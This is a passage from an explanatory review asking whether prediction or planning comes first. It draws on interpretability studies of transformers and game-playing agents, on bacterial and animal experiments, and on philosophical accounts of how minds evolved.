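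Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the random-walk network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They could read 99.6% of intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network also encoded the streets, they wrote one intersection's pattern into the activity, fed in a move, and recorded which other intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. This test measures dynamics directly, since the experimenters choose a state and an action and look for the next state.

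The network also uses this map. When the researchers overwrote its position with a different intersection one move from the destination, it usually chose the correct move from there.

The false streets come mostly from the network losing track of where it is. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a different one can take over. This happens mainly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move in this test fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, so weak tracking explains many of the failures. On rides with detours, where the network was forced to take its least likely legal turn three times in four, the same repair raised the success rate only from 63%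 to 72%.

This defense covers only the network trained on random walks. In the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read 12.7% of intersections, and their probes identified the next intersection for 23.5% of the moves they tested, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk network. Yet 97% of the routes the shortest-path network produced in Vafa and colleagues' study were the shortest possible. Its training routes contained no wrong turns, so it could give excellent directions without learning what follows one.

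### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues later tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

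The network's forces were inaccurate. A program that searched for a formula to fit them returned expressions like $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law when it was applied to a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of this on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, symbols for neighboring bins were no more alike than symbols for distant ones. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates from the network's symbols only roughly ($R^2$ = 0.86), and a network that can't measure distance accurately has little chance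 of finding a law that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors, then varied how many past positions each network was given. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well. They call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

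The second result is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is roughly

$$a \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $r_t$ is now its position at time $t$. A network that holds the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore already contains something close to the force, as a linear combination of the three. A better test would be to repeat Vafa and colleagues' experiment on these networks and see whether they learn the law of gravity from a few examples.

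The Keplerian network also suggests that a predictor can have the wrong physics and still have a coherent model. An ellipse is a coherent description of an orbit, but it isn't a rule for getting from one state to the next. If a rocket nudged the planet, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would no longer describe its orbit, but Newton's law would still apply to its new position and velocity. The training data contained no nudges, so training didn't require the network to handle them.

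### Text and video

All these tests require researchers to know the world's true state at every step. Ordinary text and video come with no record of that state, and as Liu and colleagues note, a probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. The question of coherence is therefore much more open for language and video models than for models of Othello or Manhattan.

The direct evidence on language models is mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle that had enough clues but scored only 0.21 for compression, which means it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that meant the same thing. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models. According to Beckmann and colleagues' summary, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that language models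 can form a representation from the text they are given but sometimes fail to use it.

Zhu argues that text should be good material for learning dynamics, because it describes what people do and what happens as a result. Predicting the next word sometimes means predicting the consequence of an action. This gives us a reason to expect a world model, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Today's language models are also trained further after the prediction stage, often with rewards, so we can't tell from a finished model what it learned from prediction alone.

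Video usually comes without a record of anyone's actions. Zhu separates models that learn how scenes tend to unfold from models that predict how a scene responds to an action. Like the Keplerian network, a video generator of the first kind could continue familiar motion well but lack information about what an intervention would change.

### A stage or a stopping place

Partial models might become coherent with more training, or prediction might produce something different in kind that stays incomplete however long training continues.

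The best evidence for a stage comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who examined checkpoints of a smaller random-walk network throughout its training. The network first learned which turns were legal and roughly which direction the destination was in, and it learned to identify its exact intersection only later. The sense of direction is a heuristic, since it favors turns toward the destination without comparing routes. Early on, the network's patterns grouped together intersections with the same legal turns, and training then separated the members of each group. That early grouping closely resembles the "enough of" a board that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello networks, and in Manhattan it was a step toward a full map. This is a single training run, but the gradual sharpening of Shai and colleagues' fractal fits the same pattern.

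Other networks learned only part of their world. The one trained on altered street lengths was far larger than the shortest-path network and was trained on more than ten times as many rides, but its map was about as bad. In the orbit experiments, the Keplerian networks predicted better than the Newtonian ones, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. More training on the same data would therefore not have favored a switch to computing forces.

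Training on prediction does turn partial models into coherent ones, but only to the extent that the distinctions they lack change what comes next often enough in the data. Almost every street mattered in this way when the training data were random walks, but not when they were shortest paths.

This is a problem for planning with such a model, because a planner considers some moves that no sensible driver would make, and a network trained on sensible behavior has seen few of them. The shortest-path network would be unreliable for predicting whether a driver could recover from a wrong turn, even though its directions were nearly always the best available.

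## In what order did animals come to predict and to plan?

Natural selection favors the ability to predict only if it helps an organism survive or reproduce. Biologists have found several ways prediction can help without planning, including some in organisms without a nervous system.

### Bacteria that prepare for a change

When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings immediately warm from below 30°C to 37°C. Oxygen becomes scarce only later, on the way to the gut. The cell then needs different proteins for respiration, which take time to make, so a cell that started making them when it warmed up would have an advantage.

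Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether warming alone starts this switch. They warmed cultures from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful, and measured gene activity across the genome. The bacteria still turned down their genes for oxygen-based respiration. Across all genes, the response to warming correlated with the response to a real loss of oxygen (r = 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match), while the response to ultraviolet light did not (r = −0.06).

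The link between the two responses is not a fixed constraint of the cell's chemistry, because it weakened too quickly when bacteria evolved under the opposite pattern. Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew bacteria in an environment where oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half, and the correlation between the responses fell from 0.53 to 0.19 at 16 minutes after warming and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes. The researchers concede that some regularity other than the trip to the gut may have produced the link originally.

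Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found a similar link between two sugars. *E. coli* in the gut meets lactose first and maltose soon afterward. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Bacteria can plan ahead* (2009), lactose partly activates the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not activate the genes for lactose. This preparation helps the bacteria grow faster on maltose, but it is a disadvantage when maltose does not follow. Bacteria that the researchers grew on lactose without maltose lost the early response after several months, or 500 generations according to the science writer Carl Zimmer in *Microcosm Week*.

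There is little evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that such anticipation may be ubiquitous. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a search for it across 203 pairs of growth conditions in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*. Only two pairs showed statistically significant signs of anticipation, and in the stronger case the bacterium probably just can't distinguish two similar foods. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (2022) counts only two earlier reports of anticipation in *E. coli*.

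These bacteria don't plan, despite the Weizmann Institute's headline, because they never compare courses of action. It is doubtful that they have even a partial world model. *Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021) calls a process anticipatory if it operates now to provide a function the organism will need later. A heuristic can meet that definition. The rule "when it gets warm, change respiration" works because oxygen usually falls after warming, but the cell need not represent that fact separately from its response.

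Simulated networks of chemical reactions can do somewhat more than this. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also let simulated cells evolve by random mutation in a world where food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. One successful network held a protein in reserve until the first signal ended, then converted it into the food-gathering form in time for the food. The reserve worked as a brief memory of what had happened, which is a simple state estimate.

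### Subtracting one's own movements

When an animal moves, it changes what it senses. Turning the head sweeps the whole scene across the eyes, much as if the world had moved. Many nervous systems deal with this by using a copy of the command they send to the muscles. A *forward model* is a mechanism that uses such a copy to predict the sensory effects of a movement.

*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) recounts one of the founding experiments, which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published in 1950. A fly normally turns to follow a moving scene, but it doesn't react this way to the apparent motion that its own turning causes. The experimenters rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of this apparent motion, and the fly circled continuously once it had started to turn. If flies switched off the reflex while moving, the rotation would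 have made no difference. The circling makes sense if the fly's brain subtracts the motion it expects from the motion it sees, because with the head reversed, the subtraction adds to the actual motion instead of cancelling it.

Some circuits that use these copies hardly predict anything. A male cricket's song can exceed 100 decibels at the source, and a single identified neuron dampens the cricket's hearing in time with its wingbeats. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* (Schöneich and Hedwig, 2014) reports the same kind of timed inhibition in neurons that help trigger escape from a predator's air current. Such a circuit has to register when the wings move, but it needs no information about what the song sounds like.

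The African mormyrid fish has a harder problem. It emits electric pulses to communicate and to sense objects, and also has receptors for the faint electric fields of its prey. Each pulse disturbs these receptors for about a tenth of a second, so if the fish blocked their signals completely after every pulse, it would miss prey.

Curtis Bell showed how the fish cancels the input it expects from its own pulses. He paralyzed a fish so that its brain still issued the command for a pulse but no pulse followed, then delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the fish's brain at first responded strongly to the artificial pulse, but within minutes the response almost disappeared. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, in a pattern roughly the inverse of their original response. This "negative image" had been cancelling the expected input,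 and it gradually faded without the pulses.

Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018) showed in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* that cancellation helps the fish detect prey-like signals. Detection got worse when they disrupted the changes in neural connections that produce negative images. The predictions can also depend on the surroundings. In *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, Wallach and Sawtell recorded from swimming fish and found that the brain cancelled the effects of movement on another electric sense, even though those effects depended heavily on what was nearby.

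The fish doesn't need to plan to make this prediction, because its brain has already issued the command and there are no alternative actions to compare. Its circuit resembles the second network in the cart-and-pole agent, which ran once per step on the action just taken. The circuit is a clearer case of a partial world model than the bacterial link, because the fish learns what follows its own action and can correct that prediction without changing what it does next.

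A forward model could later become part of a planner. If an animal could feed it a command while holding back the movement, the model would predict what the movement would have done. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* suggests that such prediction may underlie people's ability to rehearse movements mentally. But to plan, the animal would also need to propose several commands, predict the effects of each more than an instant ahead, and rank the results. The anatomy also doesn't suggest that forward models simply developed into planners. Electric fish cancel their own signals in hindbrain regions that resemble the cerebellum, whereas research on planning in mammals has concentrated on the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

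### Separating planning from habit

An animal that walks straight to food may have planned its route, or it may be repeating turns that earlier rewards reinforced. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik separated what rats had learned about a maze from what reward had trained them to do. One group found food at the end of the maze every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group found none for the first ten days and improved much less. After this group found food on the eleventh day, its errors fell almost at once to the level of the rats rewarded all along.

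The second group must have learned much of the maze's layout while there was no food to reach, which Tolman called latent learning. These rats therefore had a model before they could use it to get food. But they may have had other reasons to learn the maze, such as looking for a way out, and their species could perhaps already plan.

A later test, *outcome devaluation*, is mainly associated with Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. The experimenter trains a rat to press two levers that deliver different foods, then makes one food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by pairing it with nausea. When the rat returns to the levers, neither delivers food, so the rat can't discover by pressing that one of them leads to a food it no longer wants. A rat that presses out of habit should treat the levers as before, while a rat that connects each lever with its food should press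 the lever for the devalued food less.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a test of this type on three groups of rats, in a study of whether the drug impairs decision-making. During five minutes without rewards, all three groups pressed less on the lever whose food they had just eaten. Chance alone would produce an overall effect this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (F(1,27) = 26.33). The cocaine made no significant difference. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) found the same sensitivity in mice after limited training, using two flavors of a liquid food.

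This rules out a habit that ignores outcomes, but it doesn't establish planning in the sense of Bush and colleagues. A rat might recall the unwanted food as it approaches a lever and hold back, without comparing its options. An agent with a successor representation would also pass the test, since it can revalue a stored forecast without simulating anything.

The psychologists' distinction between habit and goal-directed action is also, by itself, weak evidence about evolutionary order. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how goal-directed actions can become habits with practice. So within one animal's life, goal-directed action often comes before habit, even if habits evolved much earlier.

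### When planning beats a fixed route

An animal that already knows its surroundings may still do no better by planning than by repeating what worked before. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to test when planning helps. A prey animal had to cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety. A predator that moved about one and a half times as fast pursued it three-quarters of the time and moved at random the rest.

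The planning prey simulated its own moves and the predator's replies, used the results to choose a move, and started again after every real move. With a limit of 5,000 simulated states, it could examine all its options only about six moves ahead, and the shortest route to safety took fourteen. The habitual prey picked a complete route from a collection that had worked before, and was more likely to pick the more successful ones. It followed that route to the end, wherever the predator went.

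In open grids, which represented open water, prey that planned were more likely to survive when they could see farther. But prey that relied on habit did about as well as the planners at every visual range, because nearly all successful escapes followed the same simple routes along the edges.

The researchers then added obstacles, which blocked both movement and sight, at ten levels of clutter with 20 random grids each. Planning and habit did about equally well with few obstacles or very many. Planning was clearly better in between, where the prey could hide behind an obstacle, wait, and choose a different way out depending on where the predator had gone. When the researchers restricted the planner's sight in grids with a intermediate number of obstacles, it did no better than a habitual prey that could see far.

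Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with real habitats by measuring how unevenly the gaps between obstacles were spread. Planning had a clear advantage in the grids that resembled land, especially those with patches of open and closed ground like a savanna. In the grids that resembled coastal seabeds or coral reefs, the difference was not statistically significant, though it was close for the coastal grids (p = 0.07). When vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see roughly a hundred times farther than in water. Mugan and MacIver propose that this change, together with patchy vegetation, helped make planning worthwhile. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) describes a related argument by MacIver and colleagues that the longer view over land first drew some fish out of the water.

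The simulation supports this hypothesis only in part, because it compared planning with a weak form of habit. The researchers gave the habitual prey fixed routes taken from the planner's successes, so that both would start with the same knowledge. But a real animal's habits can depend on what it sees. An animal can follow a rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" without planning, and that rule might have done well in the grids where fixed routes failed. So the results show that responding to the predator's movements helps prey in patchy terrain, but not that the response has to come from planning.

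A further experiment suggests how an animal could add planning gradually. The researchers built a third kind of prey that followed stored routes in confined areas and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected ones. It survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. This fits Ruthenis's idea that an agent could at first plan in one region of its model and rely on habit in the rest.

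The simulation can't show whether models came before planning, because the prey starts with a complete map and an accurate model of the predator. Comparing living animals is more informative. Mugan and MacIver note evidence that fish and reptiles have maps of their surroundings, but less evidence that reptiles plan, and they suggest that fish may use their maps for purposes other than planning. They also think planning probably began in a calmer setting than a chase, such as an early mammal finding its way around a new territory by smell.

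### Philosophical accounts of the order

Philosophers have tried to work out the order from what each ability requires. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett arranges creatures in a series. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection removes the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad action without being killed by it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they take from their culture, especially words.

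In Dennett's series, the inner model appears together with its use for choosing actions, so there is no separate place for an animal that predicts without planning. The electric fish is hard to fit in because it learns to predict what follows its own pulses, which a Skinnerian creature doesn't need to do, but doesn't use the prediction to test actions in advance. The series works better as a list of ways to find good behavior than as a history of the parts involved.

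Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), argues that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. A flexible response is worth having when conditions vary in ways that matter to the organism and it has reliable signs of which condition it faces. The bacterial experiments fit this well, because the anticipatory responses declined once warmth or lactose no longer predicted what came next. But the argument applies to both prediction and planning, so it doesn't show which evolved first.

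Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) comes closer to giving an order. The simplest animals in his account link one cue to one response, as a cricket does if it flees from any sudden air current. Enemies can easily exploit such a link, since predators can hide the cue and prey can fake it. This favors animals that track an important feature of the world through several cues. Eventually some animals acquire *decoupled representations*, internal states that track the world without being tied to a particular response. Sterelny treats the origin of preferences as a separate problem, because drives like hunger and fear can select actions even in an animal with no representation of a goal. On this account, an animal could track its world in detail without planning.

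Ruth Millikan argues that describing the world and directing action began together. In a 1995 paper, she uses the term "pushmi-pullyu representations" for those that do both at once. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there, and neither function exists without the other. She holds that such representations are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, which are useful only to a creature that can combine the two by inference.

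The bacterial response to warming illustrates Millikan's point. If it represents falling oxygen at all, it does so only by changing the cell's respiration. But describing and directing are different from predicting and planning. A state that both describes and directs can concern the future, as the bacterial one does, long before any animal compares possible actions. So Millikan's view is compatible with prediction coming before planning, although it conflicts with the idea that animals first built a neutral picture of the world and later acquired aims. The electric fish may be a problem for her view, because its negative image looks close to a pure description, and the fish uses it by subtraction, without inferring actions from goals.

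In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that the earliest vertebrates, for which he uses lizards as a stand-in, acted toward goals and adjusted their behavior by checking the results. Early mammals, represented by squirrels, could also imagine possible actions and their outcomes before choosing. Great apes added an understanding of causes, and humans added shared goals and norms. In this account, goals come before simulation, as they did in Ruthenis's story about the game-playing network, and much of the world model develops after planning has begun. If Tomasello is right, prediction and planning developed in alternation, with a modest model making simple planning possible and later models extending it.

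### Living species are not ancestors

Tomasello's lizards and squirrels have been evolving for as long as humans have. A living lizard can suggest what an early vertebrate was like, but it may have lost abilities its ancestors had or gained ones they lacked. The bacterial cases are even more misleading. If *E. coli* evolved its response to warming in the guts of warm-blooded animals, then that response is younger than those animals, and possibly younger than planning. It shows that an organism can anticipate a change without a nervous system, but not when that ability first evolved. Daily clocks are better evidence that anticipation is ancient, because even single-celled cyanobacteria have them.

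Biologists can infer the order better by comparing many branches of the family tree. If an ability occurs on all the branches that descend from one ancestor, the ancestor probably had it, unless the branches evolved it separately. Circuits that use copies of motor commands occur in insects, crustaceans, sea slugs, fish and mammals. Mugan and MacIver point out that lampreys, which are jawless fish, share the basic layout of the brain structure that supports habits in mammals. Evidence for planning is more scattered. It is strongest in mammals and birds and, among invertebrates, in jumping spiders and cephalopods such as octopuses. This suggests that planning arose several times, in animals whose relatives already had habits and simple predictions.

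The pattern could also arise because researchers have tested rats for planning for decades but have run far fewer such tests on fish and lizards. A fish that fails a test designed for rats may not have understood the task. Passing a test doesn't identify the mechanism either, since an agent that uses the successor representation can pass a devaluation test without planning. Fossils preserve eye sockets and the shapes of braincases, so they can show that an animal saw farther or had a larger brain than its ancestors, but not how it used its sight or its brain.

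## When both appear in an AI system, which comes first?

Checkpoints saved during a neural network's training can show whether it learned to model its world before it learned to plan. Comparing finished networks of different sizes can show only which ability needs the larger network. Systems whose designers trained the world model first show that a model can exist without planning, but they can't show which ability would otherwise develop first, because the designers chose the order.

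### An agent that learned to plan

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free and learns from reward. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square. The network updates all three layers three times before every move. Each update passes information between neighboring squares, which suits a procedure that traces a route one square at a time.

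The researchers looked for plans in the form of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". For example, if a box sits two squares to the left of a target and the square between them is empty, a plan to push the box to the target would have "right" as the push direction for both the box's square and the empty one. Linear probes could read both facts from the agent's memory of a single square far more accurately than similar probes could work them out from the board.

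The plans also changed in ways that suggest the agent evaluates them. In some puzzles, the agent's memory first held a short route that was impossible because the agent couldn't get behind the box, and a few updates later it held a longer route that worked. When a plan took two boxes to the same target, it later changed to take one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it.

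To test whether the plans guide the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short path to the boxes, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short path, and its pattern for a direction to the memory of the first square on the long path. They did the same for box routes in another 200 levels, and counted a success when the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes.

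| Layer altered | Agent takes the long path | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent also plans better when it has more time. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals off a corridor with another box at the far end. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five steps before it could act. When the corridors were two squares long, it solved at least half the levels without waiting, but when they were 14 squares long, it needed to wait three steps to do so. This would be expected if the agent searches back along the corridor, because a longer corridor would take longer to search.

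### What the checkpoints show

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent could solve only if it first stood still for five steps.

Probes could first read the agent's plans in the same early period that the agent began to benefit from waiting. In all three layers, the more accurately the probes could read the plans at a checkpoint, the more extra puzzles the agent solved by waiting. At about the same time, the agent also became able to improve its plans while it waited. The plans and the use of extra time are therefore probably part of one process.

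These results don't show whether a world model came before that process, because the probes measure the agent's plans, not its knowledge of the dynamics. A planned push includes a prediction about where a box will go, but the probes cover only pushes the agent intends to make. Measuring its knowledge of the dynamics would also require testing what it predicts for other pushes, such as pushing the box up when it intends to push it right.

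The probes might also miss an early world model, because they are scored against the agent's later moves. Early in training, the agent moves erratically, so its path is hard to predict. A probe would then score poorly even if the network already represented exactly how boxes move.

The correlation is also weak evidence about small differences in timing, because any two abilities that improve early in training will tend to correlate across checkpoints, even if one lags slightly behind the other. A million moves covers thousands of puzzles, so a short stage of modeling without planning could begin and end between two checkpoints.

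There is some reason to expect no such stage in this type of agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how another trained DRC agent builds its plans. Some of the numbers in its memory directly represent directions. For instance, a high value on a square can mean that a box there will move right. A box that moves right ends up one square over, and the network's weights copy the high value to that square, which extends the plan by a step. Other weights work backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets a different route replace it.

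These weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the game's dynamics. The same weights build the plan, so this part of the world model couldn't have been complete before the planner existed. The network might still have learned one-step prediction first, through weights that extend a route by a single square, and only later learned to chain the steps together and discard the routes that fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other trained networks, but examining trained networks can't establish whether training passed through such a stage.

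*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) measured dynamics but not planning in a different system, a robot-control network with no separate world model. Probes could read from the network's activity how the scene was about to change, and they did so better when the network had more pretraining. No study seems to have measured both dynamics and planning over one training run.

### Larger and smaller language models

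Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They tested whether each model chose "a" or "an" correctly before a predictable word such as "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two sometimes chose "an", and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The middle models had far fewer active features representing the coming word when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The largest model had many of these features active either way.

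The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". This doesn't prove that knowledge comes before the ability to use it in planning, because a model might not calculate the answer until it writes the number, and so not have it available when it writes the verb.

As models grow, their ability to produce a planned word improves faster than their ability to choose earlier words that lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen asked the models to complete rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the rest of the line to fit it.

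Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a wider gap between what a model represents and what it uses. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes, again with couplets. If a model chooses its rhyme in advance, the line break before the second line is a natural place to store it, so they trained probes to read the coming rhyme from the model's activity there. To check whether later words can be read this way in any text, they also tried to read the word eight tokens ahead in ordinary passages, and did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

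In all three families, the probe could read the rhyme more easily at the line break in larger models. For Gemma-3, the probe was more accurate at the line break than one token later, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the largest Gemma model, this switched the second line to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the figure is uncertain because they used only five pairs of couplets. It had almost no effect in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which kept using the last word of the first line. The rhyme may be readable at the line break simply because the network copies information from the word just before it.

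These results support a modest version of "before", in which the information is present in models that don't use it at that point. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is much larger than the Gemma model that uses its stored rhyme, so size doesn't predict which models use the information, even among finished ones. Treating size as a stand-in for training time would require checking whether a large model early in training resembles a fully trained small one. An upcoming rhyme is also part of the model's own output, not of the dynamics of the world.

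### Systems trained to model first

As Li and colleagues point out, the designers of an agent with a built-in world model decide how that model is learned. Some train it in a separate stage. The best-known example is a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, says their method trains a model of the environment in its own exploration stage, without rewards. They trained a controller to earn reward only afterward. In their car-racing task, this controller was a simple function from the model's internal state to a steering action, so even the finished system did not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense.

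Later systems kept the order but used the model in different ways. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict from a large collection of internet video, then from a much smaller amount of robot video labeled with the robot's actions. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes how such predictors are used to plan. The user supplies an image of the goal, and a search procedure looks for actions that should lead to it. It typically tries many random action sequences in the model, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and tries similar new ones. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a model of Minecraft from recordings, then practiced inside it to improve its policy, which is background planning. When Dreamer 4 acts, it just follows the policy.

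Designers can also build in search from the start. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games, searches with its model while still learning that model, so its first searches use nearly worthless predictions. It resembles AIXI, whose planning procedure is fully specified before it has learned anything.

Some designers deliberately delay planning. In *Second Thoughts* (2026), the agent doesn't plan for its first 20,000 steps, so that it has time to learn a model. After that, planning switches on once the agent's reward has improved by less than 5% over the previous 50,000 steps.

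A model may also need much more training before anyone can plan with it. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) attaches a planner to two world models at several points in their training. One model was trained only to predict, and the other was also trained on which actions had been taken. Planning with the second model succeeded 11% of the time after one pass through the training data, 63% after three passes and 77% after ten. Planning with the first never succeeded more than 24% of the time, and its success rate had fallen to 9% after ten passes. So a network can learn to predict but remain of little use to a planner for much or all of its training. The researchers supplied the planner each time, so these figures only show when planning becomes possible.

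Even when training happens in stages, the world model can keep improving after planning begins. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) keeps the world model fixed while training a planner to use it. But it also describes a repair for bad predictions, which involves running the planner in the real environment, training the model on the planner's failures, and then retraining the planner. The planner finds situations that the model gets wrong, so the model may gain much of its accuracy after planning has started.

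### Text first, reward later

Developers usually train language models to predict text before training them with rewards, so a world model learned from text would come before most of a model's training to reach goals.

Pretrained models seem able to predict some consequences of actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a language model to predict what each possible action in a game would lead to. A separate component scores the predicted results, and the agent takes the action with the best score. The agent succeeded 61.7% of the time when the language model had received no training on the game's transitions, and 66.4% when it had. The trained model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The language model is clearly a partial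 world model, but the researchers supplied the planning by writing the procedure that compares the actions.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a way to train a language agent on prediction without adding a planner. The agent tries out actions and learns to predict their results, such as the error message that appears after someone enters an invalid date on a website. This prepares the same network for the next stage of training, in which it learns which actions to take. The agent doesn't use its predictions to compare actions later.

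Pretraining can also teach a network something between predicting and planning. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network trained to predict other agents' behavior had learned reusable pieces of behavior. A second network learned to steer the first by altering its internal activity, and a single steering signal could produce a series of purposeful movements, such as going to an intermediate destination. When reinforcement learning chose among these signals, it solved tasks with rare rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning could not. The first network had learned these pieces before it was given any reward, but they are parts of a policy, and a network can have them without being able to predict the results of its actions.

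A language model could learn about the world and learn to plan from the same text, so the order of its training stages doesn't show which ability came first. To find out at which stage a model learned to plan, researchers would have to run the same tests on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Scoring prediction and planning separately

Most tests of agents give one score for success at a task, so an agent that doesn't understand its surroundings can score the same as one that understands them but can't plan. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding and planning separately. Its benchmark has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. The agent first explores a world without rewards for as long as it chooses, then takes one of three kinds of test: filling in a hidden part of a scene,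 noticing when one of the rules changes, or producing a series of actions that brings part of the grid to a target arrangement.

An agent that did well on the first two tests and failed the third would have a world model without being able to plan with it. Warrier and colleagues didn't find such a clear split. They compared five language models from 2025 with a human standard, set at the 80th percentile of repeated human attempts at each problem. The models scored below that standard in every world and on every kind of test. Newer models have replaced all five, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

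The models' main difficulty came earlier, in how they explored. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and see what would happen, while no model used more than 7% on the two combined. The models also tended to stick to the rules they had worked out, even after noticing that new observations contradicted them. An agent that explores badly will do badly on all three tests, which hides any difference between how well it can predict and how well it can plan.

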